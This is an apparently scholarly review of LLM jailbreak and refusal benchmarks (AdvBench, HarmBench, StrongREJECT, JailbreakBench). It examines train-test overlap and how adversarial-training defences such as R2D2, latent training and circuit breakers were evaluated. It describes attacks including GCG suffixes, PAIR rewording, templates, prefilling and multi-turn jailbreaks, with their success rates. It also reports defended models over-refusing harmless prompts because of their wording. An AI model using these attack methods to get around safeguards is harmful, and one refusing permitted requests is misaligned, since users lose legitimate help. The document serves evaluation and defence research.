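As with related items in BeaverTails, the developer should keep all the requests for one behaviour together. Drawing a small sample requires the same care. Several attack papers tested on 50 AdvBench requests, and Golchin and Wetter warn that many requests in such a subset may be near-duplicates of one another.

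### The family tree

AdvBench supplied prompts directly to StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SomaliBench. It was also a model for part of HarmBench, which supplied prompts to JailbreakBench and SomaliBench.

StrongREJECT has 313 prompts. Souly and colleagues took 25 from AdvBench and 67 from six other existing sources, and contributed 221 of their own, some of which they generated with language models. They filtered the existing prompts in several steps:

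1. They dropped whole categories that models almost always answered, such as lobbying.
2. Going from the longest prompt to the shortest, they kept each one only if its embedding was not too similar to that of a prompt already kept.
3. They removed any prompt that at least one of nine well-known models readily answered.
4. They sorted the rest into six categories of harm and rejected vague or unanswerable prompts by hand.

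Only 5% of AdvBench survived.

HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 200 of which are "standard", meaning plain requests without an accompanying document or image. Mazeika and colleagues modelled these on existing datasets, including AdvBench and the TDC set, but don't describe them as copies. They wrote a large set of behaviours by hand after reading four companies' usage policies. AdvBench and HarmBench are closely connected, since Zou and Wang worked on both.

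*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, and pairs each behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic. It takes 18 of the harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or TDC, and the other 55 are original. It also keeps AdvBench's format, in which each request comes with an opening sentence of agreement that the attacker tries to make the model produce.

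Newer datasets still draw on the same sources. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) built SomaliBench from 50 AdvBench prompts and 50 of HarmBench's standard behaviours, after removing near-identical prompts across the two. He verified Somali translations of all 100 and tested four small open models in both languages. The models refused 83% to 100% of the English prompts but only 5% to 60% of the Somali ones. Most of the Somali answers from three of the models were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, and the models often failed on harmless Somali prompts too, so the gap is not clear evidence that they had learned only the familiar English wording.

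These connections are easy to miss in a list of benchmarks. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, review thirteen public collections of prompts that ask for malicious code, counting AdvBench and JailbreakBench separately. They followed up about 190 references to find more collections, and 24 led back to ones already on their list, which they take as a sign that the collections cite each other densely. They did not pool refusal rates because the prompts and judges differ too much. *Strong but Brittle* (2025), a paper on attacks against reasoning-based safeguards, reports experiments on "5 distinct jailbreak benchmarks", four of which are AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench.

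### Training on AdvBench and testing on its descendants

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse everything in AdvBench and then tests it on the newer datasets. How much the training raises the model's refusal rate depends on which requests count as overlapping with AdvBench. The table again uses assumed refusal rates of 98% for familiar requests and 70% for unfamiliar ones.

| Test | Share copied from AdvBench | Inflation if only copies are familiar | Share from AdvBench, HarmBench or TDC | Inflation if all of these are familiar |
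|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 2 points | 8% | 2 points |
| JailbreakBench | 18% | 5 points | 45% | 13 points |
| SomaliBench (English) | 50% | 14 points | 100% | 28 points |

By this measure StrongREJECT is much more independent than the other two. To remove the overlap from the training data, a developer would have to delete every AdvBench request for the same behaviours as the copied prompts, perhaps several hundred in total. AdvBench contains an average of nine requests per behaviour, so deleting only the 25 prompts that appear in StrongREJECT would leave many near-duplicates of them.

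Xue and colleagues found that wording can also trigger refusals, so even newly written prompts may give an inflated score if they use blunt commands and openly criminal vocabulary, as AdvBench does. In their main experiment, Golchin and Wetter tried to measure this by rewording the requests to remove such vocabulary.

Good scores on several tests related to AdvBench are weak evidence that a model refuses harmful requests in general, because a model that has only learned AdvBench's style could also score well on them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model with a general tendency to refuse has a 95% chance of scoring well on any test, while a model that has only learned AdvBench's style has an 80% chance on a related test and a 20% chance on an unrelated one. A good score on a related test then favours the general explanation by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Three such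 scores favour it by only 1.7 to 1, even if they are treated as independent evidence. One good score on an unrelated test favours it by 4.75 to 1.

A bad score on a related test is more informative. With the same numbers, it favours the narrow explanation by 0.20 / 0.05, or 4 to 1, because a model that has really learned to refuse should also refuse prompts so close to its training data.

Results on StrongREJECT are also likely to agree with those on AdvBench because Souly and colleagues deliberately kept only prompts that leading models refused, which made a low attack success rate (ASR) on direct requests likely from the start. Golchin and Wetter tested ten models on the original wording of each set, after removing duplicates from AdvBench and the 25 shared prompts from StrongREJECT. The average ASR was 3.86% on AdvBench and 3.54% on StrongREJECT, though a newer version replaced one of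 the ten models in the second test. The shared prompts therefore cannot explain the similarity. Souly and colleagues intended StrongREJECT as a test of jailbreaks, and little can be learned about a model from a high refusal rate on its unmodified prompts.

### The case for the newer datasets

The newer datasets were designed to fix known flaws in AdvBench. Souly and colleagues removed near-duplicates and wrote 71% of their prompts anew, and Chao and colleagues made each of their 100 behaviours distinct. HarmBench's other 310 behaviours are requests for copyrighted text or come with a document or an image, so they look quite unlike AdvBench. HarmBench also added an official validation and test split.

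Chao and colleagues compared attack success rates on prompts from each source and found them relatively consistent, which is some evidence that a prompt's source made little difference to their results. They attributed the remaining differences to the mix of topics. This is a rough check because only 18 of the prompts came from AdvBench. One attack succeeded 69% of the time against the open model Vicuna. On 18 prompts, that rate has a standard error of about 11 points, so a moderate difference between sources could go unnoticed.

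At least one of the four models in that comparison, Llama 2, also could not have trained on AdvBench, because Zou and colleagues attacked it when they introduced the dataset. Consistent rates for such a model suggest that the copied and new prompts are about equally difficult, but they don't show what would happen after training on the copied ones.

Results on the older and newer sets can also differ widely. When Zou and colleagues fitted a separate string to each AdvBench request, their attack succeeded 56% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat. In JailbreakBench, the same kind of attack succeeded 3% of the time. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower rates to harder behaviours and a stricter judge. The judge alone could account for much of the gap. On their 300 examples, a judge based on refusal phrases, like the one from Zou's project, matched human labels only 56% of the time, while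 the judge they chose, Llama 3 70B, matched them 90.7% of the time.

JailbreakBench labels each behaviour with its source, so an evaluator can calculate separate refusal rates for the 18 AdvBench prompts and the 55 new ones. If a model trained on AdvBench refuses both groups about equally often, familiarity with the copied prompts is probably not raising its score by much. A large gap could mean that familiarity is inflating the score, but with so few prompts the evaluator would need to repeat the comparison on other datasets before relying on it.

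## HarmBench and its validation and test split

Unlike AdvBench, HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, includes a list of prompts that developers should keep out of training. Of its 510 harmful behaviours, 100 are for developing attacks and defences and 410 are for testing only. A developer who follows this split can report a refusal rate on behaviours that were not used in training. However, those behaviours come from the same source as the rest, and because the whole dataset is public, the split only works if people choose to follow it.

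### How the researchers chose the behaviours

Before writing the behaviours, the researchers had GPT-4 condense the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into a single summary to guide them. They later reviewed the candidates several times to remove or change "dual-intent" behaviours, which many people would want help with for legitimate reasons. For example, someone asking for encryption code could be writing ransomware or security software, so refusing the request is not clearly right.

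HarmBench also aimed to include a good share of behaviours for which a language model would help more than a search engine. To check this, one researcher ran ten-minute Google searches on 20 random behaviours from each of three datasets. The searches found the needed information for half of the sampled AdvBench behaviours, but for none of the sampled HarmBench contextual behaviours, in which the request refers to a document supplied with it.

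| Category | What the model receives | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A plain request | 40 | 160 |
| Contextual | A request and a document it refers to | 20 | 80 |
| Copyright | A request for the text of a protected book or song | 20 | 80 |
| Multimodal | A request and an image it refers to | 20 | 90 |

The behaviours also fall into seven topics, such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. The researchers made the split by sampling from each combination of category and topic, then adjusting the numbers by hand. The validation set therefore has nearly the same mix as the test set, which helps with choosing settings but also makes the two sets about as similar as they could be.

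A HarmBench score depends heavily on which categories it covers. When Mazeika and colleagues gave direct requests to Qwen 72B Chat, an open model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 8.5% on the standard behaviours and 18.3% on all 400 text behaviours, which implies a rate of about 28% on the contextual and copyright behaviours together. These figures also combine validation and test behaviours. This isn't a problem if the model was trained on neither, but readers can't assume that a published HarmBench score refers to the official test set.

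### The rule and the reason for it

Mazeika and colleagues prohibit tuning attacks or defences on the test behaviours, or on behaviours with the same meaning. Their explanation is mostly about attacks. They wanted to know how well automated attacks work on new behaviours without much manual adjustment, and an attack is no longer automated if somebody picks its settings by hand for each behaviour. They also expected people to optimise attacks and defences for whatever the benchmark measures, which can improve the scores without improving the methods.

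The part of the rule about meaning is harder to follow. A developer who deletes exact copies of the 410 test behaviours from the training data still breaks the rule if a reworded version remains. HarmBench sets no threshold for when two behaviours count as identical in meaning, so each developer has to decide.

Training on other public datasets can also break the rule, because they may contain HarmBench's test behaviours. HarmBench's standard behaviours are modelled partly on AdvBench, so some AdvBench requests are probably for the same acts as the test behaviours. Some of JailbreakBench's behaviours come from HarmBench.

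HarmBench applies the same principle to the judge. Some earlier attacks used one judge both to guide the search for a jailbreak and to score the result. HarmBench therefore has a validation judge, which developers may use while building a method, and a test judge for the final score. The two judges start from different base models, but the researchers trained the validation judge on half of the test judge's training examples. On answers that people had labelled, the validation judge made 51 errors and the test judge made 41, with 26 in common. Mazeika and colleagues consider the two judges distinct enough to keep the final score valid. However, the test judge shares about half of the validation judge's errors, so an attack tuned to exploit the validation judge's errors would keep some of its advantage on the final test.

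### What the split can and cannot detect

The HarmBench rule excludes three of the five degrees of overlap between training and test prompts: exact copies, near-duplicates, and the same behaviour worded differently. If a developer follows the rule, a high score on the test set can't be due to memorised prompts.

Even with the rule, the validation and test sets share a source, because one team wrote both from the same summary of company policies, with the same older datasets in mind. A model that has learned the team's choice of topics and phrasing will do well on either set. The test set is therefore an in-distribution test for anyone who trains on the validation set.

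Developers can compare their scores on the two parts to look for overfitting, but the validation set is small. If a model refuses about 95% of the text behaviours in both parts, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

SE = √(0.95 × 0.05 × (1/80 + 1/320)) ≈ 0.027

The gap would have to exceed about 5 percentage points before a developer could be fairly confident that it was not due to chance.

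Nobody enforces the rule against training on the test set, and developers may be tempted to break it because the validation set is small. Its 80 text behaviours are enough for choosing settings, but developers usually want hundreds or thousands of harmful requests for training, and they can easily get 320 more from the test set.

### A split that researchers made for themselves

In *TAP*, Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) used most of HarmBench for training. They trained diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps, to decide whether to answer, wait for more information, ask for clarification or refuse.

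One research team at first trained on 256 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours and reported results on all 400. They later found this overlap in an audit, described it as benchmark contamination, and switched their main results to the 144 behaviours they had not trained on.

Testing on training behaviours made little difference for two early versions of the system, judging by their published refusal rates. One version refused 83.5% of all 400 behaviours and 79.2% of the 144 held-out ones, so it must have refused about 86% of the 256 training behaviours. With an overlap q of 256/400 = 0.64, the inflation was 0.64 × (0.859 − 0.792), or about 4 points. The other version refused 16.3% of the 400 and 17.4% of the 144, so it did no better on the behaviours it had trained on.

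Preeti and colleagues made their own split of HarmBench, using the first 256 behaviours in the list for training and the last 144 for testing. Only 80 of the text behaviours belong to the official validation set, so at least 176 of the 256 training behaviours came from the official test set, which the HarmBench rule forbids using for training. They disclosed this split, but a score on their 144 behaviours isn't comparable with a score on the official test set.

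Splitting the list by position also produced an uneven mix of topics. The held-out part has 44 copyright requests, but only seven about illegal activities and one in the "general harm" category. With only one prompt, even a perfect score in "general harm" is almost no evidence of how a model handles that category.

### The similarity audit

For their main safety experiment, Preeti and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, on 2,851 harmful prompts. These were 256 HarmBench behaviours, 509 AdvBench requests, 90 JailbreakBench behaviours and 1,996 paraphrases written by Llama 3.1. The paraphrases were phrased directly, as first-person role-play or as indirect hypotheticals. The trained model refused all 144 held-out behaviours.

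They then checked whether those 144 were too similar to the training prompts. A first filter compared the opening 60 characters, which catches copies but not rewordings. For the second check they converted every prompt into an embedding and found each held-out behaviour's highest cosine similarity to any training prompt:

| Highest similarity to a training prompt | Held-out behaviours |
|---|---|
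| Above 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | 27 |
| Below 0.65 | 113 |

The two closest matches were both requests for passages from novels, and for each one the training set had the same request for a different book in the same series. It is debatable whether these count as the same behaviour, since the copyrighted text differs but the reason to refuse is the same.

The model refused everything, including all 113 behaviours with no close match. The 95% Wilson interval for this refusal rate is about 97% to 100%, so near-copies can't explain the high score. However, this kind of audit compares prompts one pair at a time, so it would not reveal that the same people had written the training and test behaviours with the same policies in mind. Preeti and colleagues accept that the model may have benefited from patterns shared across the whole benchmark.

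### The same models on XSTest

The researchers also tested LLaDA-8B on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, which other people wrote for a different purpose. The table gives refusal rates after training on different sets of harmful prompts.

| Harmful prompts in training | HarmBench, 144 held-out behaviours | XSTest, 200 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 456 from HarmBench and AdvBench | 100% | 20.5% |
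| A similar set that includes the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts | 100% | 100% |
| The full set of 2,851 | 100% | 100% |
| The full set without "XSTest-train" prompts | 100% | 89% |
| A sample of 500 from the full set | 100% | 99.5% |

The HarmBench score is the same in every row, so readers can't tell from it that the first model complied with most of the unsafe XSTest prompts. The WildGuard classifier flagged 91.5% of those prompts as harmful, so they are not especially hard to recognise.

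Some of the paper's other models caught only 0% to 10% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. Those figures are misleading because a labelling error had put these prompts into the training data as questions to answer. The 20.5% comes from a model that saw no XSTest prompts in training, so it is a better measure of how far training on HarmBench and AdvBench carried over.

It is less clear whether the 100% refusal rate for the full set is independent of the training data. Preeti and colleagues describe the XSTest prompts as unseen in training, yet in another experiment they remove "XSTest-train" prompts from the full set, and the refusal rate falls to 89%. The lower figure is safer to use, and it is still a large improvement on 20.5%. Adding more prompts of the same kind probably does not explain the improvement, because a sample of 500 did nearly as well as the full 2,851 despite being hardly bigger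 than the set of 456. The researchers attribute the improvement to the variety of the paraphrases.

The model trained on the full set also refused all 313 StrongREJECT prompts. A comparison of words and word pairs found that 26 of those prompts closely matched a training prompt, which is about the number expected, since StrongREJECT took 25 prompts from AdvBench. The other 287 had no close match, so the result is reasonable evidence that the model had learned to refuse more than its training prompts. All 100 JailbreakBench behaviours had close matches in the training data, so the researchers rightly don't count that dataset as a held-out test.

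The model did not refuse any of the safe XSTest prompts either, but only 0.4% of its responses met the researchers' criteria for being helpful. It usually responded with a stock sentence promising a helpful answer.

Preeti and colleagues also tested training without HarmBench prompts, and their results conflict. When they replaced the HarmBench prompts with about 500 from AdvBench, two versions of their system refused only 3.1% and 0% of HarmBench's text behaviours. But when they removed the HarmBench prompts from the full training set, LLaDA-8B still refused all 144 held-out behaviours. It did so again after training on 800 prompts described as AdvBench only, which must include repeats or paraphrases because AdvBench has just 520 requests. These results don't establish how well training on AdvBench prepares a model for HarmBench.

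### A defence with two descriptions of its training data

One defence shows how easily readers can lose track of which prompts were for training. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) study an attack that presents a harmful request as one side of an ethical dilemma. Their defence, Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR), trains a model to discuss the ethics of such a dilemma without giving practical help. They made the training examples by turning existing harmful prompts into dilemmas and added 1,500 harmless instructions from Alpaca.

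In one appendix, Chua and colleagues list five sources for the harmful prompts: HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench, a competition dataset and a set made for adversarial training. They describe 100 prompts from StrongREJECT as the test set. Later in the same appendix, they list the training sources as JailbreakBench, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. If the second list is correct, some or all of the test prompts may also have been used in training.

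The difference matters because the reported results are very good. The dilemma attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 66% of the time before the defence and 1% afterwards. If the first list is correct, the main known overlap is the share of StrongREJECT that comes from AdvBench, about 8 prompts in a sample of 100, which could not account for a fall of 65 points. If the second list is correct, q could be as high as 1, and the test would show mainly that the model had learned to handle requests from its own training set.

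Chua and colleagues trained the defence on dilemmas and then tested it on more dilemmas, so a low success rate for that attack was likely. They also tried two other attacks, one based on persuasion and one on disguising the request. Their success rates fell from 20% and 23% to zero, which suggests that the protection extended beyond dilemmas. These tests also used StrongREJECT prompts, so they don't resolve the question about the behaviours.

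The defence also raised the model's refusal rate on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, from 3% to 27%. A version trained on whole conversations kept the refusal rate at 3% and still held the success rates of all three attacks to 0% or 1%.

It is also unclear whether the training prompts came from HarmBench's validation set, its test set or both. The researchers measured their own attack on a sample of 100 HarmBench behaviours spread evenly over the categories. This sample may be fine for comparing attacks, but other researchers can't keep those behaviours out of training unless they know which ones were sampled.

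### What a usable split needs

A split should keep requests for the same behaviour together. HarmBench mostly does this because the researchers removed repeated behaviours before dividing the list. Judging by the two novels in the similarity audit, copyright requests that differ only in the title of the work should also be kept together.

The split should also be published as a file that lists each behaviour by a permanent identifier. "The first 256 behaviours" is precise only if everyone has the behaviours in the same order, and a random sample cannot be reconstructed without a list of its members or the code that drew it. The file also lets other developers search their own training data for the test behaviours, including reworded versions.

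Finally, each published score should come with a statement of which dataset the model trained on, which part of it and how many prompts. Preeti and colleagues list the training set for every result, which is more than most papers offer, but their descriptions of the XSTest prompts are still inconsistent. Errors like this are easy to make when people describe the data after the experiment. SafeTuneBed, Hossain and colleagues' toolkit for comparing defences, avoids some of them by giving each training set a named entry in the code that records the source file, the sample size, the share of harmful examples and any safety data. The program loads the training data from that entry.

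## Adversarial training methods scored on HarmBench

In adversarial training, developers train a model on harmful requests that contain an attack, so that it learns to refuse them. Papers on these methods often report HarmBench scores. HarmBench's split keeps the test behaviours out of training but doesn't hold out any attacks, so a good score can mean different things depending on which parts of the test were new to the model.

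Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse the request about sneaking a cat into a hotel, with a string of odd characters added at the end. A request about stealing the hotel's bathrobe, with a similar string, tests a new behaviour under a familiar attack, while the cat request hidden in a long role-play tests a familiar behaviour under a new attack. A full evaluation would cover all four combinations of familiar and new behaviours and attacks, but most published results test new behaviours under a mix of familiar and new attacks.

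### How R2D2 works

Mazeika and colleagues introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) in the HarmBench paper. It trains a model against GCG, the attack from the AdvBench paper, which searches for a string that makes the model begin a harmful answer. GCG needed about 20 minutes to attack one request to a model of this size, which is far too slow to repeat from scratch at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and improves them gradually while the model trains. At each step, the program:

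1. draws eight requests from the pool at random
2. runs five steps of GCG on each, against the current version of the model
3. calculates an "away" loss, which is high if the model is likely to begin the harmful answer
4. calculates a "toward" loss, which is high if the model is unlikely to give a fixed refusal
5. adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, so that the model stays useful
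6. updates the model to reduce the total

If p_h is the probability of the harmful opening and p_r the probability of the refusal, the total is

L = −log(1 − p_h) − log p_r + (loss on harmless conversations)

The away loss is about 2.3 when p_h is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p_h is 0.1. Every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied. The full run had 500 updates, so the program drew each place in the pool about 22 times on average.

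GCG succeeded against the finished model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, then one of the most resistant open models. Zephyr 7B is a closer comparison because it has the same base model and similar fine-tuning but no safety training. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) for the finished model and Zephyr 7B on HarmBench's test behaviours.

| Attack | Standard, Zephyr | Standard, R2D2 | Contextual, Zephyr | Contextual, R2D2 |
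|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 84.9% | 1.3% | 87.7% | 50.6% |
| GCG, used in training | 88.7% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 23.5% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 82.9% | 5.3% | 89.8% | 35.8% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such templates | 96.9% | 8.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% |
| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request | 69.2% | 57.2% | 86.4% | 65.4% |

Each column uses the same behaviours, so the difference between 0.0% and 57.2% on standard behaviours must come from the attack. R2D2 resisted the human-written templates well, although it had not trained on them either. Those templates leave the original request intact, as GCG does, while PAIR rewords it. PAIR may therefore succeed partly by removing phrases that the model had learned to refuse. Rewording can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler attack that has another model write new prompts, without adjusting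 them to the target, succeeded only 0.6% of the time on standard behaviours.

Even without an attack, R2D2 answered half of the contextual behaviours, which refer to a supplied document. Most models did worse on these than on standard behaviours, by 23 points on average, but R2D2's gap of 49 points was the largest in the comparison.

Adding GCG's string to contextual requests cut the attack success rate against R2D2 from 50.6% to 23.5%, which means the attack made the model more likely to refuse. R2D2 had apparently learned to treat such strings as a sign of a harmful request, so part of its excellent score against GCG probably comes from recognising the attack.

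### Continuous and latent adversarial training

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced GCG with an attack that needs much less computation. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers. The attack nudges these numbers, within a fixed distance, in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. The altered numbers need not correspond to any real text. Each attack needs only ten nudges, and the whole training run took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

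CAT and CAPO are two versions of an adversarial training method. Both train models on a set of harmful requests that comes with HarmBench for adversarial training, and the resulting models were scored on the first 40 behaviours of the HarmBench test set. CAT also trains on harmless conversations, while CAPO uses a form of preference training that does not require them.

These models had not been trained against attacks written in words, but their training still gave them some protection against such attacks. CAT reduced GCG's success rate against Gemma 2B from 70% to 5%. Against Mistral 7B, it reduced GCG's rate from 87.5% to 17.5% but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. CAPO reduced PAIR's rate against Phi-3 Mini from 40% to zero, but with only 40 behaviours tested, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

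The researchers also trained Gemma and Phi-3 with the same preference method but without the nudges. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points for one model and rose by 2.5 for the other, a change of one behaviour out of 40 in each case. In this experiment, exposure to the requests during training was not enough to protect either model against GCG.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the nudges deeper in the network, to the numbers that its hidden layers pass on. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had Mistral 7B generate the training requests from AdvBench examples. They kept requests of medium length, grouped similar ones and took one from each group. Their results for Llama 3 8B suggest that plain refusal training can do much more than Xhonneux and colleagues found:

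| Training added to Llama 3 8B | GCG | Prefilling | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 48.8% | 8.9% |
| Refusal training without attacks | 3.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |
| Refusal training with nudges to the input and hidden layers | 0.9% | 6.8% | 3.3% |

In prefilling, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. GCG's success rate fell by 19 points, and about 16 of those came from training without attacks, but this training made PAIR slightly more successful.

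The two experiments used different models, losses and training requests, any of which could explain the disagreement. The model may also have trained on requests similar to those in the test. The training requests descend from AdvBench, so a test drawn from AdvBench or a related dataset would share a source with them. Sheshadri and colleagues name the attacks and the judge in their main description of the tests, but don't say where the requests came from. They scored answers with StrongREJECT's judge and found similar trends with HarmBench's, but using HarmBench's judge doesn't mean that they used its prompts.

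### Circuit breakers and their similarity filter

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents an alternative to adversarial training that uses no attacks on the model during training. The method, called circuit breakers, trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Andy Zou led both this paper and the AdvBench paper, with partly different teams.

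"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" runs each harmful example through the original model and the one in training, then compares their internal representations (the numbers in certain hidden layers). One loss penalises any positive cosine similarity between the two, which pushes the new representation away from the one that led to harmful text. A second loss keeps the representations of harmless text as they were. Averaged over ten tests, one of them without an attack, the attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. R2D2 averaged 31.7%.

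To make the harmful examples, the researchers had an uncensored model write short requests and answers. They then removed every example with a BLEU score above 0.3 against any of HarmBench's standard behaviours. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences two texts share. In its usual form it is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of single words in one text that also occur in the other, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. B lowers the score of texts that are too short and is otherwise 1.

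The earlier hotel requests show what such a filter catches. "Please explain how to sneak a cat into a hotel which bans pets" has 13 words, 11 of which match the original request. The matching shares for sequences of one to four words are 11/13, 9/12, 7/11 and 6/10, which give a BLEU score of about 0.70, so the filter would remove it. The version about getting a kitten past reception asks for the same thing but shares no two-word sequence with the original, so it scores zero and would stay in the training data. Like other text matching, the filter catches copies and near-duplicates but not rewordings.

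Zou and colleagues also filtered the training examples only against HarmBench's standard behaviours, not the contextual ones, though their scores probably include both. Averaging the HarmBench paper's R2D2 rates for standard and contextual test behaviours, with standard ones counted twice because there are twice as many, gives 7.8% for GCG, 21.1% for AutoDAN and 59.9% for PAIR. Zou and colleagues give exactly these figures for R2D2. The filtering therefore probably left out about a third of the scored behaviours. A short generated request is unlikely to be a near-copy of one about a particular document, but it could easily ask for the same kind of help.

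The researchers chose their settings using requests from HarmBench's validation set with attacks applied, which the benchmark allows. Some of the attacks they call unseen may therefore have influenced those settings, though none appeared in training. They also included XSTest in the harmless training examples, so it is not an independent test of over-refusal for these models. They instead measured over-refusal on 500 real conversations, and the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3.

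Zou and colleagues tested new behaviours more directly than the filter could by dividing the training data into six categories of harm, training a separate model on each, and attacking every model with requests from all six. Each model was best protected in the category it had trained on, and its protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to that one. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalised better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. The full training set covered a wide range of categories, so the good HarmBench scores of models trained on it are probably due in part to familiar topics, even where no training prompt matches a test prompt.

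### Training and test prompts compared

Methods published in 2026 use similar components. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) starts with 1,000 harmful requests from STAR-1, a safety dataset. An attacking model works on each request until it finds a successful jailbreak, and the resulting prompts are used in training reasoning models. The trained models are tested on HarmBench, StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and AdvBench. HarmBench and StrongREJECT both draw on AdvBench, so the four tests are less varied than they appear.

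| Method | Harmful requests used in training | Selection or filtering | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 180 attacked requests | HarmBench's rule against tuning on test behaviours | All 400 text behaviours, with separate validation and test results |
| Continuous training | HarmBench's adversarial-training set | No text filter reported | First 40 HarmBench test behaviours |
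| Latent training | Requests generated from AdvBench examples | Medium length, one from each group of similar requests | Direct requests and five attacks, using the StrongREJECT and HarmBench judges |
| Circuit breakers | Requests and answers written by an uncensored model | BLEU of at most 0.3 against HarmBench's standard behaviours | Probably the standard and contextual test behaviours |
| *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* | 1,000 requests from STAR-1 | Attacks continue until each request yields a jailbreak | HarmBench and three other public sets |

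Of the selection steps in the table, only the circuit breakers filter compares the training text with HarmBench. R2D2 and continuous training use material from the HarmBench project, so their tests are in-distribution even if no test behaviour appears in training.

The attacks used for testing are also well known by now. *DACE* (November 2026) is tested on attacked prompts that the HarmBench team computed and released in 2024. They come in equal shares from 15 methods, ten of which tailor their prompts to a particular model. A prompt tailored to a model from 2024 may have little effect on a newer one. Because the prompts are public, developers can also train on them. *MAGIC* (2026), in which an attacking and a defending model train against each other, also reports results on HarmBench's plain and attacked prompts. A low ASR on a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence that a model would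 resist an attacker who adapts to it.

The scores are also harder to compare because they come from different judges. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* uses Llama Guard. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues checked several judges against human labels. The version of Llama Guard they tested agreed with the labels 67% of the time, compared with 93% for HarmBench's own judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues more generally that language-model judges do not reliably measure resistance to attacks.

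### What later tests found

Xhonneux and colleagues, who did not work on HarmBench, retested R2D2 on their 40 behaviours. GCG and AutoDAN never succeeded. PAIR succeeded 60% of the time according to their results table, but 40% according to their text. The higher figure is close to the 57% in the HarmBench paper, so the retest reproduced both R2D2's strength against GCG and its weakness against PAIR.

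Zou and colleagues probably reused the earlier R2D2 results for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, since the figures match exactly. They also added attacks that were not in the HarmBench paper, and again only some of them worked. Prefilling succeeded 47% of the time, directly attacking the model's input embeddings 46%, and translating the requests into other languages 5%.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2 had become sensitive to phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please". It answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests written in HarmBench's commanding style. The researchers' own version of Zephyr answered nearly all 40, but Phi-3 Mini trained with CAT answered only 65%. When the researchers reworded harmful HarmBench requests politely, R2D2's ASR was 12.5%.

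The polite requests allow a rough estimate of how much R2D2 depended on familiar wording. Its ASR on standard direct requests was 1.3%, so politeness added about 11 points. Switching from GCG to PAIR on the standard behaviours added 57 points. By this estimate, the loss of familiar phrasing explains about a fifth of that 57-point rise, and other features of the attack explain the rest. If there were 40 polite requests, as the reported percentages suggest, the true share could be anywhere from under a tenth to over two-fifths. It could also be higher because, according to the researchers, the judge missed some harmful answers.

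Most of R2D2's failures against PAIR occurred because its training didn't include that type of attack. Overlap between training and test prompts matters more for direct requests, where R2D2 did well on the plain format and badly on requests with a document. The evidence doesn't let us separate these two effects for latent training and circuit breakers. Plain refusal training produced much of latent training's gain against GCG, and circuit breakers worked best on topics close to their training data, so familiar material may have helped both methods.

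Zou and colleagues limited their claims for circuit breakers to single-turn conversations, in which an attacker sends only one message. People can also approach a harmful request gradually over several messages. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a 2024 paper titled "LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet". Removing HarmBench prompts from the training data would not prepare a model for such conversations, because single-turn tests do not include multi-turn attacks.

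## WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and the Tülu 3 models

In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released two large collections of prompts for safety training, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. Each has a training part and a test part made by the same process. Ai2 used both training parts to train its Tülu 3 models and both test parts to score them. It also published the models' training data, so outsiders can examine how Tülu 3's safety scores relate to its training. This was unusual. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) note in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on a popular leaderboard had released their fine-tuning data at the time.

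### How Ai2 built the datasets

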